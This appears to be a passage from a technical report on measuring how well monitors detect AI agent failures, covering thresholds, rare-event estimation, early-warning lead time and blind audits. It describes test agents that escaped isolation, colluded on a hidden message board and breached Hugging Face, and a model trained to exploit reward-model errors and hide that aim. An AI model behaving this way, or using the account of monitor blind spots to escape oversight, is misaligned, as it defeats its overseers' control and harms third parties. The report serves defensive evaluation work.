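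### Setting the threshold on harmless cases

Harmless runs are plentiful, so developers often use them alone to set a threshold. To allow 1% false alarms, they can score 1,000 harmless runs and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The detector then flags exactly 1% of those runs, but its false alarm rate on new runs depends on which runs were sampled. In 95% of samples, that rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

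This uncertainty also affects sensitivity. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the detector caught 75% of obvious failures at a true 1% false alarm rate. With a threshold set on 1,000 harmless runs, it could catch from 66% to 81%. If the developers had only 100 harmless runs and used the highest score as the threshold, the range would be 32% to 89%. Developers should therefore measure the false alarm rate again on harmless runs that resemble those in deployment and that they did not use to set the threshold.

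Counting the wrong unit can cause a larger error, as it did with the deception probe that Cooney and colleagues re-examined. The probe scores each token (a word or word fragment) and averages the scores over an answer, so a threshold for 1% false alarms should be a value that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting this caused the drop in sensitivity mentioned earlier, from 96% to 73.2% on a set of role-playing tests. The correction did not change how the probe ranked the answers, so its AUROC would not have revealed the error.

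Because the correction lowered sensitivity, the original threshold must have been so low that the probe flagged more than 1% of harmless answers. Differences in answer length could make the threshold too low. Suppose 980 harmless answers have 200 tokens each and 20 have five each. The short answers contribute about 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens, but they are 2% of the answers. If their average scores are all above the threshold, the false alarm rate is at least 2%.

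The probe's developers warned that small choices, such as which layer of the model to read, could change its sensitivity a lot at a fixed false alarm rate. Anyone who publishes a sensitivity should therefore also report how many harmless cases they used to set the threshold and what unit they counted false alarms in.

### Choosing which runs to read

After deployment, a detector's misses are among the runs it passed. Weighting can correct for uneven review, as described earlier, but only if reviewers find some failures to weight. Suppose a detector has passed 100,000 runs, of which 50 are failures, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. A random sample of that size will contain 0.5 failures on average, and about 60% of such samples will contain none.

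Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Say 2,000 of the passed runs scored just below the threshold and contain 40 of the failures, while the other 98,000 contain 10. Reviewers could read 500 runs from each group. Importance sampling is more general, because it gives each run its own chance of selection. Reviewers then weight what they find to undo the uneven selection:

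$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the estimated share of failures, and $z_i$ is 1 if the $i$th sampled run is a failure and 0 otherwise. A uniform draw would pick that run with probability $p_i$, while the draw actually used picks it with probability $q_i$.

In the example, $p_i$ is 1/100,000 for every run. If half the draws go to each group, $q_i$ is 1/4,000 for a run near the threshold, which gives a weight of 0.04, and 1/196,000 for any other run, which gives a weight of 1.96. Reviewers will find about 10 failures near the threshold. These contribute $10 \times 0.04 / 1{,}000 = 0.0004$, or 40 failures in 100,000 runs. A single failure from the other group would add 196 more.

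Reviewers will find one of those 10 low-scoring failures in only about 5% of samples. When they do, the estimated number of missed failures will be around 236. Otherwise it will be around 40. The estimate averages 50, the correct number, so the method is unbiased, but most samples give an estimate that is too low. If the detector had flagged another 150 real failures, its true sensitivity would be 150 / 200, or 75%. The estimated sensitivity would usually be 79% and occasionally 39%.

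If reviewers read only runs near the threshold, $q_i$ would be zero for all the others, and no weighting could account for the failures among them. One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the sample uniformly from all the runs, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. Another is to choose runs using a second detector that uses different evidence, since the first detector's scores will be lowest for the failures it can't detect.

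Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the cases into strata and give each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share $w_j$ of the cases. Within a stratum they favour the cases on which the classifier seems most likely to be wrong, judging by measures such as its uncertainty. The estimate is

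$$\hat{\epsilon} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_{jk}}{q_{jk}},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of labels in stratum $j$ and the other symbols have the same meaning within each stratum. Every stratum is sure to get some labels, even if the classifier's scores are misleading.

They tested the method on six datasets that already had labels, so they could compare each estimate with the true error rate. The table gives the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method. A value of 2 means, roughly, that random sampling would need twice as many labels.

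| Dataset | True error rate | Labels | Importance sampling | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 18.8% | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

Importance sampling did poorly on the breast cancer data, where the classifier's scores did not predict its errors well, and the combined method corrected this. The combined method was worse on the handwritten digits. The largest reported gain was about 9, on another set of digits with a 1% error rate and 100 labels.

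These gains may not carry over to rare failures. The lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%, 44 times one in 10,000. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also assume that reviewers always give the right label, which is doubtful for subtle failures. They estimate a classifier's overall error rate, and for a failure detector almost all of those errors would be false alarms. To estimate misses, reviewers would have to count only failures that the detector passed.

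### Estimating how often a model fails

Researchers can try to calculate how likely a model is to produce a failure that almost never appears in real use. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

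Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the model's answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They compute this vector from the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They then weight each harmful answer from the unsafe version by $p/q$, where $p$ is the answer's probability under the original model and $q$ is its probability under the unsafe one. Both probabilities are easy to compute, because a model gives a probability for every token and an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

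Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original has a 5% chance of producing it. The unsafe version will produce it about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the unsafe version blends its token probabilities with the original's or switches to the original after the first few tokens.

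Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary attempts per request. The estimates generally matched, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check is weak for the rarest failures because it excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. One harmful answer in 10,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. If the true rate is one in 50,000 and a harmful answer appears in the 10,000 attempts, the measured rate will be at least five times too high.

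The check also can't reveal mistakes by the language model that judges which answers are harmful, because both methods rely on that model. If the judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimated failure rate can't fall much below 0.1%, however rare real failures are. If the judge misses half the harmful answers, this halves the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AutoMonitor-Bench, studied even rarer failures in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, without using a judge. They point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build and tune the unsafe model, and such examples are hard to get when the failure is very rare. Their method instead trains a copy of the model to raise a surrogate, a score that can increase gradually before the failure has ever occurred. For example, if the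 failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing the delete command. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty's strength as the weights become more or less uneven.

To get a known answer, they mostly chose a very simple event, the appearance of a particular token $v$ in the output. Before each token, the model gives an exact probability that the next one will be $v$. Adding these probabilities up until $v$ appears, and averaging over ordinary outputs, gives the probability of the event:

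$$\mu = \text{average of } \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}],$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$ and $L$ is the length of the output. If the model gives $v$ a probability of two in ten billion at each of 50 positions, $\mu$ is about one in 100 million. Every output contributes to this average, even though almost none contains the token.

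For GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained copy needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens each to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the known probability. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million outputs. Including the computation used to train the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

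The method did less well when three tokens had to appear in any order. It was 11 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for a combination with a probability of about four in a million. But ordinary sampling was about 150 times more efficient for a combination that appeared in 0.7% of outputs, because training the copy took more computation than it saved. Real failures often require several steps, so these combinations may be a better guide to how the method performs in practice.

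Longer transcripts could also be a difficulty, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratio $p/q$ over all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the ratio were 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be about 21,000. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens from models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They acknowledge that nobody has a set of realistic failures whose true probabilities are known precisely enough for this kind of test.

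### From one prompt to many

A failure rate measured on one prompt may not apply to another, even a rewording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

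Jones, Tong and colleagues had studied how such risks grow with the number of prompts in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025). Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent prompts exceeds $\tau$ is then

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds $\tau$, a deployment with 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance, so testers can't measure that part of $F$ directly. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to rarer and riskier ones.

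Their method needs a failure probability for every test prompt. Sampling would have taken too much compute, so they used the probability of one pre-written harmful output instead, according to Angell and colleagues. This probability can be far too low if the model usually expresses the same harmful content in other words.

Angell and colleagues replaced it with their own estimates and tested the forecast. They randomly divided the 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% to make the forecast, and compared it with the highest risks among the other 70%. The forecast was close, but the test was easy because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and rewordings of one request could fall into both groups. The risks in the second group were also importance-sampling estimates, so the test checks the extrapolation but not the estimates.

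Another group of methods estimates how likely a randomly drawn prompt is to trigger a failure when the model always chooses its most likely next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared such methods on small models, using target tokens with known probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Some of the methods search for triggering prompts and use importance sampling. For the rarest targets, they often found no such prompts and so estimated the probability as zero. The usual error measures are undefined at zero, so earlier researchers adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which testers would not have in practice.

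Parulekar and Liu's own method works on the model's activations rather than searching for prompts, and it reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through eight levels, the event has a probability of one in 100 million. The method depends on an approximate model of the activations, so its estimates can be biased.

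The paper also proposes an error measure that remains finite at zero and lets users decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper's own method usually did better when both kinds of error were weighted about equally, while an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. Overestimating may be the more acceptable error in a safety decision.

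### Failure rates and catch rates

None of these methods measures how often a detector catches a failure. They estimate the model's failure rate $r$, whereas sensitivity $s$ has to come from running the detector on failures. An operator needs both, because the expected number of misses in $N$ runs is

$$N r (1 - s).$$

With a million runs, a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the operator can expect 10 missed failures. If the sensitivity was estimated from a test in which the detector caught 18 of 20 failures, the number missed could be from 3 to 30. If the failure rate is also known only to within a factor of ten, the number could be from 0.3 to 300.

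An altered model that fails often can supply more test cases for the detector, but it may not fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose an agent can cheat by either overwriting the grading script or loosening a numerical tolerance. The original model overwrites the script in 20% of its rare failures, and the altered one in 90%. If a detector catches 95% of overwritten scripts and 40% of loosened tolerances, its true sensitivity is 51%, but it will catch 89.5% of the altered model's failures.

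Testers can correct for this using the importance weights. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the detector flags the $i$th forced failure and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be that failure's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The corrected sensitivity is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, each overwritten script gets a weight proportional to 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and each loosened tolerance a weight proportional to 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The weighted estimate equals the true figure of 51% on average, but a few cases carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is about 16 for 100 forced failures, so they give an estimate only about as precise as 16 natural failures would.

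If the altered model never loosened a tolerance, the corrected sensitivity would be 95%. The weights would all be equal, so the effective sample size would be 100 and nothing would look wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, a high effective sample size doesn't show that the altered model has found every important way to fail. Training can also push the altered model to fail in ways the original hardly ever would, while missing the ways the original is more likely to fail.

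Searching for the most likely failure can also produce an unrepresentative test set. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) shows that the best sampling method for finding a plausible example of a rare event can differ from the best one for estimating its probability. Suppose one failing transcript has a probability of three in a million, and 1,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million. The first is the most likely single failure, but the others together account for 77% of failures. A search for the most likely example would return the first, and a test set built from such searches would contain few of the others. Cohen's proof covers only sequences of independent draws from one distribution, which are much simpler than a language model's output.

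A detector may also identify forced failures by the alteration that produced them. Angell and colleagues' method adds a vector to the model's activations, and a probe could learn to detect that vector instead of the failure. Testers can avoid this by having the unaltered model read the finished transcript and running the probe on that model's activations.

Even a few natural failures can help check a sensitivity measured on forced failures. A detector that catches 90% of failures will catch six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time, so a result that low on ten natural failures would be strong evidence that a 90% sensitivity measured on forced failures is too high.

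## Measuring how early a detector raises the alarm

A detector can have high sensitivity on finished transcripts and still never give a useful warning. If an agent deletes a customer's database at step 70, the finished transcript contains the deletion, the error messages that follow and perhaps the customer's complaint. A detector that reads all of this can flag the run even if it would have flagged nothing in the first 69 steps. To measure early detection, testers have to show the detector the run as it unfolded and record when it first raises a flag.

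### Onset, harm and lead time

Let $o$ be the step at which a failure begins (its onset), $m$ the step at which it first does harm, and $a$ the step at which the detector first flags the run. The detection delay is $a - o$ and the lead time is $m - a$. If a failure begins at step 40, the detector flags the run at step 52 and the first harm occurs at step 70, the delay is 12 steps and the lead time is 18. The two always add up to $m - o$, here 30 steps. If a failure does harm two steps after onset, even a detector that flags it at onset gives only two steps of warning.

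The delay depends on how testers define onset, and *PreAct-Bench* defines it differently from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Testers can measure lead time without defining onset, but they still have to decide what counts as harm.

Sensitivity at lead $h$ is the share of failures that the detector first flags at least $h$ steps before harm:

$$s(h) = \frac{\text{failing runs with } m - a \ge h}{\text{all failing runs}}.$$

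Sensitivity is calculated over all failing runs, including those the detector never flags. Suppose that out of 100 failing runs, a detector flags 90 by the end, 65 before the harm and only 30 at least ten steps before the harm. If the operator needs ten steps to stop the agent, the useful sensitivity is 30%, although sensitivity measured on finished transcripts would be 90%.

The average lead time is a poor substitute because it leaves out the misses. A detector that flags 10 of the 100 runs, each 30 steps ahead, averages 30 steps. One that flags 60 runs 12 steps ahead and 30 runs two steps ahead averages under nine, even though it gives at least ten steps' warning six times as often.

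How much warning time an operator needs depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, argues that the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how the agent is built. A late flag still helps with a bad edit to a document, which an operator can undo hours later, but a detector needs to flag a bank transfer before the money leaves. When a person has to respond, minutes are a better unit for warning time than steps, since ten steps may take an agent ten seconds or an hour.

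### The cost of checking at every step

As noted earlier, false alarms add up when a detector checks a run repeatedly. In a long run, even a very low rate per check is a problem. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm over 500 independent steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39.$$

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, because the detector rereads most of the same transcript each time. It could interrupt as few as 0.1% of harmless runs if its false alarms all fell in the same few runs, or 50% if no run contained more than one. Testers therefore have to try the detector on complete harmless runs and count how many it interrupts.

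Lowering the false-alarm rate per step delays the alarm, especially for subtle failures. If steps are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of 500-step runs requires a rate of about 0.002% per step. The table uses the earlier model with normally distributed scores, in which the separation is 3 for obvious failures and 1 for subtle ones. It assumes that every step after onset gives an independent score.

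| False alarm rate per step | Average steps to flag an obvious failure | Average steps to flag a subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 55 |
| 0.002% | 7 | about 1,060 |

At the stricter setting, most subtle failures would reach the end of a 500-step run before the detector flagged them.

False alarms can also make a detector look early. Suppose harm always comes at step 310. A detector that flags 0.1% of steps at random will raise an alarm at least ten steps before the harm in 26% of failing runs, so the 30% in the example above might be little better than chance. Testers can check this by counting how many harmless runs the detector flags by the same step.

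### Sepsis prediction before and after doctors act

Hospitals have already faced this problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, built by the medical-records company Epic Systems, updates each patient's risk score every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

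The AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Wong and colleagues also counted the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, for whom an alert could have made a difference. The model identified 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases and about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author attributes the gap to "our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

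In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model warned doctors of sepsis they did not already suspect. For each of 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. The earliest cutoff came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and before doctors had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests they suspected it.

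| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order goes into the same electronic record that the model uses, so the data reflect the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also suspect that the model did badly before antibiotic orders because antibiotics are among its inputs. A score that rises after the order may be accurate, but by then the doctor has already acted.

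An earlier cutoff also leaves the model less information, so leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. With the earlier cutoff, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model lost 0.09 without using orders, reliance on orders may account for only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss.

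### Comparing windows of different lengths

Another possible cause of the AUROC of 0.47 is that patients without sepsis were scored over longer periods, which would tend to raise their highest scores. The published figures imply that the model flagged about a fifth of these patients at all three cutoffs, so Kamran and colleagues probably scored them over their whole stays. Their median stay was 86 hours, whereas the median sepsis patient met the criteria after five hours.

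Suppose a worthless detector produces random scores, $n_1$ of them for a failure and $n_2$ for a harmless case. Each of the $n_1 + n_2$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

With five hours of scores against 86, that is about 0.05 instead of 0.5. A patient's successive scores are similar, so the real effect must be much smaller, but it could help push an AUROC below chance. The sensitivity of 20% doesn't have this problem, because it is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged in time.

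For AI agents, the bias can be in either direction. If testers cut failing runs at onset and leave harmless runs whole, they underestimate the detector. If they use finished runs and the failing agents got stuck in loops, the failing runs are longer and testers overestimate the detector. A worthless detector scores 0.67 when the failing runs are twice as long as the harmless ones. Testers can avoid both errors by cutting each harmless run at the same step as a failing run of the same task.

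Judging a detector by each patient's highest score can also hide how it performs from one moment to the next. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The share of positive predictions that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. Judging predictions separately is closer to what a nurse faces, because a nurse sees the current score without knowing whether it will be the highest.

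Lead times also vary widely between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, where the második version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and its median lead time from 1.9 to 10.2 hours. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero and a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours in two county emergency departments. Patients often arrive at an emergency department already ill, which may leave little time to warn anyone before onset. A company that buys a monitor for its AI agents likewise has reason to measure lead time on its own systems.

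An agent's transcript, like a medical record, can show that others already suspect a problem. A user may write "why did you do that?", another safeguard may block a command, or an employee may withdraw a permission. A monitor that reads these reactions will flag the run correctly, but only after a person or another safeguard has noticed the problem. Testers should therefore also report sensitivity using only the steps before the first such reaction.

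### Tests on partial agent runs

Researchers have begun to score detectors on agent runs while the runs are still in progress. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) evaluates a detector using 2,823 runs from three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failures included loops, chains of tool errors, drifting from the goal and fabricated results. The detector uses only measurements of each step, without a second language model reading the transcript, and is trained only on healthy runs. It caught 71% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.872.

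The detector raises its alarms with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up weak evidence over many steps. If $x_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$, the standard form is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $b$. The allowance $k$ pulls the total back towards zero while the run is healthy. The table compares a cumulative sum with a threshold on single scores, for independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold on single scores raises a false alarm about once every 465 healthy steps. The cumulative sum, with $k = 0.5$ and $b = 5$, does so only about once every 930.

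| Rise in the average score after onset | Average delay, single scores | Average delay, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| 1 | 31 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 108 steps | 38 steps |

The cumulative sum is slightly slower on blatant failures but about three times as fast on faint ones, even though it raises half as many false alarms. It relies on evidence that persists, so it would be little help with an agent that does one harmful thing and then returns to normal work.

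An attempt to repair flagged runs gives some indication of how early the alarms came, which the 71% detection rate doesn't measure. *Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that returning flagged runs to an earlier state rescued 45% of them. If that share applies to the failures the detector caught, the detector helped rescue about 32% of all failures. Some of those runs might have succeeded on any second attempt, so a fair test would also restart failing runs at random steps. Loops and tool errors also leave clear signs in step measurements, which a carefully hidden failure might not.

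*PrefixGuard*, a method from May 2026, trains monitors on recorded agent runs and tests them on prefixes, the parts of runs completed so far. It scores how well they rank runs by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the monitors ranked runs well but could not give useful alarms at a low false alarm rate. On TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks), more of the early alarms remained usable. Gao's probe had shown the same gap between ranking well and giving usable alarms.

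Language models prompted to act as judges did much worse than the monitors, but the comparison favours the monitors because they were trained on runs of this kind, while the judges were given no examples. *PrefixGuard* also estimates the best score possible from the visible evidence. Like Xu's limit on balanced accuracy, this estimate helps to separate a monitor's mistakes from failures that have left no sign yet.

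When several agents work together, a mistake by one may spread to the rest. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentForesight* that most research on such failures looks for the responsible step after the run has ended, when it is too late to intervene. Their auditor sees only the steps so far and must either let the run continue or raise the alarm at the earliest decisive error. This target is demanding because hindsight can affect which step is labelled decisive. Suppose one agent misreads a date and a second agent later books a flight without checking it. The misreading was decisive only because the second agent didn't correct it. An auditor that waits for the booking may have judged reasonably on the evidence it had, so testers should record both whether each alarm matched the labelled step and how far it was from that step.

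### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

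| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observes message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
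| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI; responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

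METR gives the same main dates. It places the start of the attack on 11 July and found that activity dropped after many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

The lead time depends on which alert counts. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came eight days after the first confirmed breach, so its lead time was negative. The 5 July alert came more than five days before that breach, and the 27 June alert about two weeks before it. Those two alerts concerned an earlier compromise inside OpenAI, and responders fixed the weakness behind it, so neither was a direct warning about Hugging Face. But both came from the same series of tests, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several of these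 signals.

In June, the delay was in the response, so a test of the detector alone would have recorded a success. Operators can measure the whole process by timing it from onset until someone stops the agent. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Its new targets are to notify staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30, so that would be ample time. The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after this one, knowing what had happened. METR did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the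 agreed scope of its investigation.

The claim also comes without a false alarm rate. METR reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs, it would send ten false pages for every 10,000 harmless runs, and each page could halt work. A stronger test would fix the monitor's settings, replay several months of runs in order, including ordinary ones, and count every page. It would also need incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor.

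### Looking for the failure during training

A developer may be able to raise the alarm even earlier by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training runs that had contributed to the main model involved. Cheating had increased over those runs. In one of them, agents had also probed the systems around them increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that counted only the total would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share.

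These are rates of misbehaviour, and they don't show when a detector would have raised the alarm. For that, testers would run one fixed detector on every checkpoint and record the first at which its flags rose above a limit set in advance. If $r$ is the true share of failing runs, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of runs that the detector flags is

$$rs + (1 - r)f.$$

When failures are rare, most flagged runs are false alarms. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a fivefold rise in failures between two checkpoints, from 0.1% to 0.5% of runs, raises the flagged share only from 1.09% to 1.45%. Testers would need about 15,000 runs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if people reviewed the flagged runs, because the review would remove most of the false alarms.

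Training can also change how well the detector works. If failures double from 1% to 2% of runs while sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, the detector catches failures in 0.8% of runs at both checkpoints, and the trend looks flat. Cooney and colleagues saw a sign of this when their Did-You-Lie probe did worse on models trained to lie than on a model only instructed to lie. Testers therefore need known failures at each checkpoint so they can remeasure the detector's sensitivity before concluding from a flat trend that failures haven't increased.

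## Blind trials of a whole audit with planted failures

A blind trial tests a whole pre-release audit. One team trains models with known faults, and another team audits them alongside clean models without knowing which are which. The trial can reveal problems that testing each detector separately would miss, such as auditors never creating the situation in which a fault appears, or overlooking a detector's flag. Each case is a whole model, so sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the auditors identify, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that they report as faulty.

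### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial with one faulty model and no clean ones. The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are supposed to reflect human judgement. Researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

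Four teams investigated the model. They first explored it freely, then received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes, using a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret.

That evidence was the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data, and it failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, partly because there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault. The teams also knew in advance that something was wrong with the model, so the trial tested whether they could diagnose a fault but not whether they would have cleared a healthy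 model.

### Automated auditors

A person can attempt such a trial only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to use new ones each time. Later in 2025, Anthropic built three automated auditors that researchers can rerun from scratch as often as they like.

The first agent investigates a model without being told what to look for. It solved the hidden-objective trial in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this trial while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other faults.

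The second agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failed runs were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 40% to 89%. A person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced and reach a verdict, so its sensitivity in practice also depends on that person.

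### Three saboteurs and two clean models

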